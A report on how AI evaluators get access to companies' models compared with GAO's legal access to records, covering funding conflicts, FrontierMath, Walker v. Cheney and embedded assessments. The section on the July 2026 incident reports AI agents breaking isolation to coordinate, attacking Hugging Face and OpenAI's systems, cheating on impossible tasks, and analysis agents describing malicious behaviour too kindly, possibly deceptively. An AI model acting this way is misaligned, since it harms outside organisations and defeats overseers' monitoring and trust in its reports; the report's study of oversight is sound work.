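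The council closed on 1 October and sent its staff home. Its websites went offline, along with 28 sites belonging to individual inspectors general, including those for the departments of Justice, Education and Agriculture, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* reported. Several of these sites carried the forms and hotlines people used to report fraud, so OMB had cut off some of the inspectors general's sources of tips without touching their own appropriations. An OMB spokesperson called inspectors general "corrupt, partisan" and said the public would no longer pay for the corruption.

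Two senior Republican senators asked OMB in a letter to reverse the decision (Collins and Grassley, 2025). In mid-November, after nearly seven weeks, OMB released almost $4.3 million to last until 30 January. The three watchdog groups sued for the rest in December, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* still listed the case as ongoing in May 2026. OMB later released another $3.1 million but postponed about $22 million until the 2027 financial year, according to spending records in OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*.

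The council may soon be abolished. House Republicans introduced a bill to do so in July 2026, and a House committee advanced it in September. Supporters cited a GAO report that found the council often missed requirements when investigating complaints against inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) objected that the bill would give the White House authority over inspectors general. OMB's deputy director for management is already the council's executive chairperson. Eric Ueland held that OMB post when Trump nominated him to run GAO.

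### Public money for AI institutes

The British and American AI institutes are also publicly funded, but their funding is less protected than GAO's. Britain's government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and by 2025 the institute advertised a budget of £66 million a year. The money comes through its parent department, so ministers can change the institute's share without a separate vote in Parliament. In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the new American institute within the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

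AI companies cannot cut either budget, but they do not need to if ministers or Commerce officials share their interest in good news. Both governments want AI companies to invest and grow, and both can move money from testing to other uses without explaining why.

### METR's donors and its free use of models

METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it has to raise money from donors every year. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and The Audacious Project, which gathers large gifts from several philanthropists. Britain's AI Security Institute has also given money, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of the organisation's three main lines of research could make good use of about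 $5 million in 2026. The total for all three is less than 2 per cent of GAO's appropriation.

METR has tightened its rules on gifts from AI company staff. In an earlier appeal for funds, it said it was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by an employee of a leading AI company or at an employee's direction. The ban probably costs METR a lot of money, since many people at these companies are both rich and worried about AI.

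The ban does not cover people who own part of a company but do not work there. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. There is no public sign that either man has tried to influence METR's findings. But it is hard to find large donors who care about advanced AI and have no stake in any company that builds it.

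Several companies have given METR free access to their models for its own research, even when no evaluation was under way, and METR also uses their models for engineering. Without free access, it would have to buy the computing time or do less research. This access can be harder to replace than a grant, because METR can ask another foundation for money, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

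METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any remaining ones in the assessments they affect. Readers can then discount a particular report. Disclosure works less well for a tie that affects nearly everything METR does, such as free model access, because readers will soon stop noticing a statement that appears in every report.

METR has another, nonfinancial tie to AI companies. It helps them write their safety policies and also assesses how well they manage risk. Someone who advised on a policy may be slow to see its faults. GAO's auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, classify this as a self-review threat, which auditors are expected to guard against.

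### Apollo's case for charging fees

Apollo charges market rates because it wants testing to grow into an established industry. It presents this as the arrangement for now and is open to other ways of paying once the field has matured.

Under its policy, Apollo Research refuses any fee that depends on an evaluation's result. It also turns down miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a company can pay for a test but cannot make a general donation or buy shares in Apollo. Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and removes from an evaluation anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the company. These four published clauses come from a longer internal policy. They deal mainly with money and do not mention former employers, friends or partners.

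A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from paying extra for a pass, but Apollo's staff may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose Apollo next year's contract. How much that matters depends on how many clients Apollo has and how much each one pays, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Apollo's new monitoring products may reduce this pressure if they attract many other customers, but would increase it if their largest buyers were also companies Apollo evaluates.

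### FrontierMath and a funder that stayed hidden

Rules about conflicts of interest help only readers who know who paid. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, learned this from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that it published in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. Epoch's paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

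Epoch added an acknowledgement to the paper on 20 December 2024, the same day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Most readers missed the added line, and the matter became a public dispute only in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch had not disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access. Without this information, mathematicians who might have refused to help OpenAI could not make that choice, and readers of the paper could not take OpenAI's role into account. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had forbidden disclosure until around the launch of o3 and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed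 only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10 per cent, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model on a somewhat different set of problems, possibly with much more computing time.

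Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding a project and who could see their work. It also published the terms of the arrangement, under which OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them so that it could check OpenAI's results independently. These changes dealt with secrecy and access to the answers, but Epoch could still accept company money.

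The mathematicians complained mainly about disclosure. A company can have good reasons to pay for a test, and Epoch might not have been able to afford FrontierMath otherwise. But OpenAI had used its contract to decide when the public could learn about its funding. A promise to disclose conflicts means little if the evaluator then signs a contract that forbids disclosure.

### Fees, donations and a small pool of experts

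METR's reports are more credible because it has no fee to lose. It also never has to show that a fee did not affect its judgement, which would be hard to prove.

Refusing fees also has drawbacks. Charities pay for safety work that benefits some of the world's richest companies, and the amount of testing depends on how much donors will give rather than on how many models need it. A foundation that exists to reduce the dangers of AI may also be more impressed by an alarming finding than by a reassuring one, which would push an evaluator in the opposite direction from a company's fee. Many donors with different views reduce this risk, and METR's list of donors is fairly varied.

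A company's fee is the more worrying of the two because it gives the company power over the evaluator's income. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. METR takes no fee, but that protects it from only one kind of pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Epoch, calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators, such as pooled funds.

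Evaluators would still find their staff in the same places under any of these fee proposals. METR says it must hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI laboratories. As company pay rises, METR needs more money from its donors to keep up. In 2025 it recruited the economist Tom Cunningham, who had been a data scientist at OpenAI.

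A former employee may know where a company's problems are likely to be, and may have left because of them. But people who leave AI companies often keep shares, which a damaging report could make less valuable, and a non-disparagement agreement can still bind them after they sell. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that she had sold all her OpenAI shares the year before to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She also disclosed that she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI. The company had since told her by email that it was releasing her from that clause.

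Friendships and hopes of a future job are harder to deal with. An evaluator can't sell them, and may not think of them as conflicts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A long one would be difficult for METR, because many of the people it most wants to hire would have to wait, and it says that finding excellent researchers and engineers is the main limit on its work.

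## GAO's legal right to see secret records

Federal agencies must by law show GAO their records, with a few exceptions. The 1921 law that created the office set this requirement, and in 1980 Congress let the Comptroller General sue agencies that ignored it. Only one Comptroller General is known to have sued, and he lost in 2002. GAO gets most of its records by asking and negotiating, and since that defeat agencies have had less reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

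### From a request to a lawsuit

GAO's auditors usually receive the documents they request from an agency. Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, sets out what the Comptroller General may do when an agency does not provide them "within a reasonable time".

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | GAO asks the agency for records | The agency, by refusing or not replying |
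| Written demand | The Comptroller General writes to the agency's head, citing GAO's authority and its reason for wanting the records. The head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why | The agency's head, by refusing again |
| Report | The Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President, the OMB director, the Attorney General, the agency's head and Congress | Only the Comptroller General, by not filing it |
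| Waiting period | GAO must wait another 20 days before suing | The President or the OMB director, by certifying that the record should stay secret |
| Lawsuit | The Comptroller General asks the federal district court in Washington to order the agency to produce the record | The court, by dismissing the case or ruling for the agency |
| Court order | The court can punish disobedience as contempt | A higher court, on appeal |

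The procedure takes at least 40 days from the written demand to the lawsuit. The full wait can be much longer, because an agency may spend months promising documents before the Comptroller General sends its head that demand. Each formal step is optional for the Comptroller General. If the Senate confirmed Eric Ueland to the post, he would decide whether to demand records from OMB, his old office.

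The certificate is the executive's most flexible defence. The President or the OMB director must certify that the record falls under one of two Freedom of Information Act exemptions, covering internal deliberations and law enforcement, and that disclosure could be expected to substantially impair government operations. Neither official may delegate the decision, and whoever certifies must give GAO and Congress a complete explanation. These conditions make a certificate politically awkward, but the decision stays with the White House, and the OMB director can certify even records that GAO wants from OMB.

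Two other exceptions apply without a certificate. GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It also cannot sue for records that a statute specifically shields from the Comptroller General, though a general secrecy law does not meet this requirement.

Under all three exceptions, the agency must still provide the information, but GAO cannot sue to get it. Because nobody can enforce this duty, an agency can easily ignore it in practice. The duty does not cover certain confidential spending, for which officials do not have to produce the usual receipts.

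An agency can't refuse to give GAO a record just because it is classified. GAO must keep the record as confidential as the agency's head must, and GAO's staff face the same penalties for leaking it as the agency's own employees.

### *Walker v. Cheney*

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a group of senior officials, led by Vice President Dick Cheney, to develop an energy policy. Two House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, suspected that the group had discussed policy privately with selected outsiders, including political donors. In April they asked GAO to find out whom the group had met. Both men were ranking members, the senior minority-party members of their committees, so they could not issue subpoenas.

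Cheney's lawyer questioned GAO's authority but sent some papers as a courtesy, including expense records that, according to GAO, did not show what the money was for. On 18 July David Walker, the Comptroller General, formally demanded to know who had attended the group's nine meetings, who its six staff were, and whom Cheney and the staff had met to gather information. He also asked how they had chosen those people and how much the group's work had cost. He asked for minutes and notes as well, but dropped that request within two weeks.

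Cheney told both houses of Congress in August that GAO was exceeding its lawful authority. Walker then filed the report that section 716 requires before a lawsuit. Over the next 20 days, neither Bush nor his budget director issued the certificate that might have blocked the case. Cheney's office gave GAO the names of the six staff in September but nothing else significant. Walker set the dispute aside after the 11 September attacks and sued on 22 February 2002.

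Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December without deciding whether Cheney had to hand over the records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* held that Walker lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires a concrete injury. Walker had no personal stake, because his successor would take over the claim if he retired the next day. Bates also concluded that any injury belonged to Congress rather than to Walker's office, relying on *Bowsher v. Synar*, the 1986 case that treated the Comptroller General as an agent of Congress.

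He then asked whether Congress had been injured and found the harm too vague. Walker had argued that the records would help Congress make laws and oversee the executive, but that could be said of almost any document. No committee had issued a subpoena for the records, and neither house had authorised the lawsuit. Bates thought a general power to sue, granted 22 years earlier, did not show that the current Congress wanted this fight with the White House.

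GAO disputed Bates's account of the facts. GAO (2003) stated that, before it sued, the chairs of two full Senate committees and two subcommittees had asked for the investigation on their committees' behalf. Bates had noticed the senators' letter, but pointed out that they had not signed it as chairmen or used committee letterhead. In January 2003, after he had ruled, the senators confirmed that they had been acting for their committees.

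*Flaws in the District Court Decision*, a critique of the ruling, argued that if an official needed more than an institutional interest to sue, the Attorney General could not enforce criminal laws. The comparison is imperfect, because the Attorney General enforces the law for the executive branch and GAO, after *Bowsher*, cannot. But the ruling was still odd because, as GAO pointed out, it left a private citizen with more power to enforce a right to government information than the head of GAO had.

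### Why GAO did not appeal

Walker announced on 7 February 2003 that he would not appeal. GAO still thought Bates was wrong, but expected an appeal to take several years and a lot of money. Private groups were suing for much of the same information, and GAO could use whatever they obtained. The ruling also left agencies' duty to provide records intact, because Bates had not ruled on that question, and GAO thought the decision applied only in unusual circumstances. An appeal also risked a defeat that would bind every federal trial judge in Washington, the only place where GAO can sue an agency for records, whereas Bates's decision bound none of them.

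GAO's statement did not mention its budget. Later that month The Hill's *GOP Threats Halt GAO Cheney Suit* reported that Ted Stevens, the Republican chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, had told Walker to drop the case or face cuts to GAO's $440 million budget. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources familiar with discussions at GAO. Walker said he had met Stevens but denied that the senator had threatened him or raised the subject of funding.

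Walker did confirm that others had made threats, although the article is inconsistent about how many. In one place he attributes the threats to a single lawmaker who was in no position to carry them out, and in another to several lawmakers over the previous year. He also said that the budget threat was one of several factors in his decision. He had consulted senior members of both parties, and most of them had urged him not to continue. His admission that the budget threat played a part is better evidence than the disputed story about Stevens, because he had good reason to play down the threats.

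The aftermath may have mattered more than the decision. In *Cheney Task Force Records and GAO Authority* (2003), Waxman told the House that GAO would in future want "an affirmative statement of support from at least one full committee" before it sued for records. Because the majority party controls every committee, this condition lets the President's allies in Congress prevent a lawsuit against his administration when his party holds both chambers, as Republicans did in 2003.

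Before the ruling, Walker warned that failing to pursue the case "could lead to a pattern of records access denials", according to FindLaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* likewise said the decision could greatly reduce GAO's leverage over the executive. The effect is hard to measure because officials who refuse requests rarely say that the ruling influenced them. GAO is not known to have sued an agency for records since the ruling.

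### Was it self-censorship?

Walker had about ten years left in his term, but tenure protected only his job. Congress could still punish GAO's staff for his lawsuit by cutting the agency's budget.

His retreat was not self-censorship in the strict sense, because GAO never obtained the records and so had no findings about most of the meetings to suppress. In August 2003 it published what it had learned about the task force and reported that the Vice President's office had withheld the records needed for a fuller account.

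But people can hold back before they have anything to publish. An overseer who stops asking for a document, for fear of the consequences, never has to decide whether to publish what is in it. Walker's admission suggests that this kind of fear played some part in his decision to stop. He also had good legal reasons, which might have been enough on their own. The threats came from members of Congress, which is GAO's client and funds it, so they do not show that the executive had frightened its auditor directly. On the evidence, Walker's decision was defensible, but pressure influenced it. The rule about committee support is harder to defend, because it committed GAO to similar restraint in future cases whose facts nobody yet knew.

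### The repair of 2017

Congress responded to the ruling 14 years later with the GAO Access and Oversight Act. The Senate passed it 99 to 0 on 17 January 2017, according to LegiScan's *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017), and President Trump signed it two weeks later.

The Act amended section 716 to state that the Comptroller General may obtain the agency records the job requires, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also instructed courts to recognise that this authority remains in force until Congress repeals it. That instruction addresses Bates's doubt about whether Congress in 2002 supported a power granted by an earlier Congress in 1980.

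The Act may not solve the whole problem, because standing comes from the Constitution and Congress cannot create it just by declaring that somebody may sue. Bates relied on a 1997 Supreme Court case in which members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law even though the law expressly allowed them to sue. A judge could accept that Congress has authorised GAO's lawsuits and still find that GAO lacks standing because it has suffered no injury.

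Later cases have helped GAO somewhat. In 2008 Bates let a House committee sue to enforce its subpoenas against White House officials, and in 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that a House committee could have standing in such a case. GAO could argue that it too now has Congress's explicit backing to seek information. Opponents would reply that those committees had issued their own subpoenas. Nobody knows who would win, so an agency's lawyers cannot be sure that a refusal is safe.

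The U.S. Congress' *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017) also settled a narrower dispute over the National Directory of New Hires, a database of jobs and wages at the Department of Health and Human Services. GAO had wanted for years to use the database to check how benefit programmes were working. A senator complained in the Congressional Record (2017) that an anomaly in the law had kept GAO from using it, although ten programmes and tax credits for people on low incomes accounted for a sixth of federal spending. The Act declared that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's access to records.

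### GAO and the intelligence agencies

GAO stopped auditing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the early 1960s because the agency was not giving it enough information. Kaiser explains that the CIA bases its claim to be exempt on its own 1949 law and on the 1980 law that gave GAO the power to sue. The 1949 law lets the agency's director account for confidential spending just by signing a certificate, which leaves an auditor little to check.

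In 1988 the Justice Department extended this resistance well beyond the CIA's accounts. GAO had begun to study how information about drug trafficking by foreign officials, including Panama's ruler Manuel Noriega, had affected American foreign policy. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, advised that GAO had no authority to conduct the study. It argued that GAO's power to evaluate government programmes did not cover the President's conduct of foreign policy.

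The opinion also dealt with intelligence files. Congress had required the executive branch to keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed about secret activities, and the Justice Department concluded that Congress meant this arrangement to be exclusive. That would prevent GAO from seeing intelligence information even when another congressional committee wanted its help. GAO disagreed, but it could not easily test the opinion in court, because the President can bar a lawsuit by designating the activities as foreign intelligence.

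Congress came close to overruling the opinion in 2010. The House voted to give GAO a clear right of access to the intelligence agencies, and the Obama administration threatened to veto the bill. The compromise that became law that October required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies GAO would examine, to write a directive setting the terms of GAO's access after consulting the Comptroller General.

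The result was Intelligence Community Directive 114, which took effect in June 2011. Under it, intelligence agencies should cooperate with GAO as fully as possible and answer promptly. But they should generally not give GAO information for reviews of their core work, which the directive defines as collecting intelligence, analysing it, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. They may decide case by case whether to share information on other subjects. During the drafting, GAO had worried that agencies would read these categories broadly.

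In practice, GAO examines how intelligence agencies are managed and rarely examines what they do. It has studied security clearances and workforce planning, for instance. Its 2014 review of how eight civilian intelligence agencies counted their contractors found that the figures were unreliable. That criticism was useful, but it did not show whether the contractors were doing anything illegal.

A lack of requests from Congress has also limited GAO. Walker told a Senate hearing in 2008 that GAO still had office space at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, but did not use it because nobody in Congress was asking it to do work there. GAO has staff with the necessary clearances. The intelligence committees have their own staff and may prefer to keep the subject to themselves.

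### Inspectors general see more, and can be stopped

The CIA has its own inspector general, who may question any of its employees and see its operational files. Inspectors general across the government have a right to all their agency's records, without having to follow a timetable like section 716's. Congress strengthened this right in 2016, after Justice Department lawyers decided that the department's inspector general was not always entitled to certain wiretap, grand jury and credit records. An agency can now withhold a record under another law only if that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

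If an agency still refuses, its inspector general cannot sue, but can complain to the agency's head and then to Congress. When the problem is especially serious, the agency's head must forward the inspector general's report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general can subpoena documents from companies and others outside government, but have to rely on their right of access to get documents within government.

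The heads of several departments can also stop an inspector general's inquiry. The Secretary of Defense can bar the department's inspector general from starting, continuing or finishing an audit or investigation that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary must decide that the ban is necessary to protect national security, and Congress must receive an explanation. The heads of the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have similar powers. The CIA's director can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

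Officials have seldom used these powers publicly. Attorney General Janet Reno did so in January 1998, when she delayed publication of her inspector general's finished report on claims linking CIA-backed Nicaraguan rebels to the crack cocaine trade. The report came out that July.

An intelligence agency's inspector general can see operations that GAO cannot, but works for someone who can stop an inquiry. Congress has not given any overseer both the inspector general's access to intelligence files and the Comptroller General's tenure.

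### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

GAO has recently had trouble getting ordinary administrative records too. Its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told staff there had been "some outright denials", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. Some agencies were withholding records of a kind they used to supply without argument, and OMB was among those refusing to cooperate. Perez later told NOTUS that GAO was working through its access problems.

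Many of the disputes concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut costs. DOGE placed teams inside agencies and gave those teams access to sensitive computer systems. In May 2026 The Washington Post reported that agencies' refusals had delayed GAO's reviews of how the teams got that access. The senior Democrat on a House committee demanded that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cooperate.

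GAO published a report on DOGE's staff in August. According to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, GAO had asked the White House and 25 agencies for information. The White House replied that DOGE employees had been trained in ethics and record-keeping, but it would not provide proof. Newhouse reported in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (2026) that GAO could not verify that all DOGE employees had completed the steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

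GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, is the clearest record of refusal. It describes an 18-month audit of six agencies to find out which systems DOGE teams could use and whether they followed security rules. Four agencies disclosed that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. GAO could not establish whether team members could change the data or only read it. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer its questions about access.

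Some agencies gave only partial answers. The Education Department supplied security rules signed by five of its six team members but ignored repeated requests for the sixth person's form. The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that one team member had undergone a background check in 2017 but would not confirm that the person had passed it, according to GAO's summary of *DOGE*.

The consumer finance, securities and education agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as their reasons. Bracken reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) that the general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO had no authority to carry out an audit for a committee's ranking member. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) counts two agencies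 that challenged GAO's authority.

NOAA's objection is weak because the law lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation on the office's own initiative, so GAO can adopt a good suggestion from anyone. This includes a ranking member, who is not a committee and so cannot trigger the law's requirement that GAO evaluate programmes when a committee with jurisdiction asks. GAO insisted that it had ample authority and that lawsuits did not reduce its right to the records. It had obtained the same kind of information from these and other agencies before, and had kept it confidential.

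Some parts of the government did open their files. In April 2026 GAO reported that the Treasury had given its DOGE team broad access to three payment systems without putting all the necessary safeguards in place, and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. On the same day it reported finding no evidence that the DOGE team at the National Labor Relations Board had used any of the board's systems during the period GAO examined. The audit gave the board a good result. The Small Business Administration may also have had nothing to hide, but it could not get such a result by staying silent.

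### What an agency risks by refusing

By early December, GAO was not known to have taken any of the six agencies to court. The agencies had withheld the records from GAO, and nobody had lost a job or paid a fine for it. An official who expects that outcome may well prefer a critical paragraph in a GAO report to disclosing what is in the records.

Even so, the legal right affected what the public learned, because GAO could name each agency that had refused, list what was missing and print the agency's reason beside its own response. An AI company that turns an evaluator away does not have to give a written reason within 20 days, and the public may never learn that the evaluator asked.

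Someone with more power than GAO had at the time can also take up a recorded refusal later. When Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, the ranking members whose requests NOAA dismissed will be in the majority, and their committees will be able to ask GAO for the same audit. A committee request would remove NOAA's objection and meet the condition Walker set in 2003 for going back to court.

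## Access by agreement at AI companies

An AI evaluator has no statute to cite when a company withholds a document. The leading developers mention outside testing in their published safety policies, but the wording leaves the decision to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of these policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with outsiders "when available and feasible".

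### How an evaluator gets in

The company invites an evaluator, sometimes at the evaluator's request, and the evaluator's staff sign an NDA. The two sides then agree on a scope, which lists the models and questions the evaluator may examine and often the dates. Finally, the company grants access. For remote testing, this is an account that lets the evaluator's software send text to a model and receive its answers. For on-site work, it may include a desk, a company laptop and permission to read certain files.

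The company can limit an evaluator's work at every step, often through settings that look technical. It decides how many requests the evaluator may send per minute, how close to finished the tested version of the model is, and whether the safety filters are on. Evaluators often want the filters off because they hide what the underlying model can do. An evaluator can ask for more access, but usually has nobody outside the company to appeal to. The company can also close the account at any time unless the contract prevents it.

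### From testing models to working inside the company

For several years, most evaluators had access only to the model. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (saved copies of a model still in development) since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025 it gave early checkpoints of its o3 model, and the versions it was considering for launch, to the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs. OpenAI described this in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

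Early access is of limited use if evaluators have too little time to test. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini than earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR warned that the models might have scored higher if it had put more effort into testing. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes deeper problems that more time would not have solved. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent anything that goes wrong during those months. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every agent and what staff do when it raises an alarm. An outsider who can only exchange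 text with a model cannot learn about these procedures. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in normal use.

Companies gradually gave evaluators more access. In 2025 Anthropic let METR review one of its risk reports using unredacted internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees, according to METR's review. Early in 2026 four companies gave METR access to their best internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, though METR still wasn't working inside the systems it was judging.

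In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The researcher found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such a limited test cannot establish that the rest of Anthropic's monitoring works, but it made it hard to argue that outsiders would have nothing to add.

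Embedding has advantages for the company too. It can show evaluators sensitive material on its own premises, under its own security, without sending copies elsewhere. But people on site overhear things, some of which may be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties that would damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Managers with that worry have a reason to keep the scope small, and the public will have trouble telling whether they did so for that reason or to protect trade secrets.

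### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI was under much greater pressure when it hosted an embedded assessment. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 of its agents found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved.

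METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by two METR employees and one Redwood employee. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

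The extra visits changed what the investigators understood. At first they worked from about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name, usually for one that had done much of the organising. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the smaller set to mislead them. But if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, its report would have been less detailed and wrong on some points, and few readers could have known.

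Even after six days, the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

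METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation of such an incident requires. According to a summary by The Decoder, a news site about AI, METR thought investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, and how the behaviour had arisen in training was outside their scope.

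The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. METR caught the analysis agents making mistakes and describing malicious behaviour too kindly, and acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also controlled the speed of the work, because it set the limit on how much text the agents could process per minute. It raised that limit tenfold over the three visits at the investigators' request.

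The scope of the investigation had a larger effect on what the public learned. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. The investigators did not examine that break-in, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. Fortune (2026) noted that only OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered everything from before the attack to the days after it. The investigators had not seen that report before it came out. The public therefore has an outside account of how OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but must rely on OpenAI for much of what is known about the break-in to its own infrastructure.

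Companies can also add questions to an investigation's scope. Redwood Research records that six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and that OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question turned out to be useful, although a suspicious reader might see it as an attempt to blame the test instead of the model. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat.

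### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues understand this as a promise of ongoing access rather than a single visit. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms but made no comparable pledge.

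A unilateral commitment is easy to make because nobody else has to agree to it, but this also means Anthropic could end the arrangement without asking anyone. Doing so would embarrass the company, and some employees who had taken the promise seriously might leave.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but each company can choose its own. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

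The Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, because a company that has publicly pledged to admit evaluators will find it harder to refuse them all, although it can still keep the pledge by admitting them on narrow terms.

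### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

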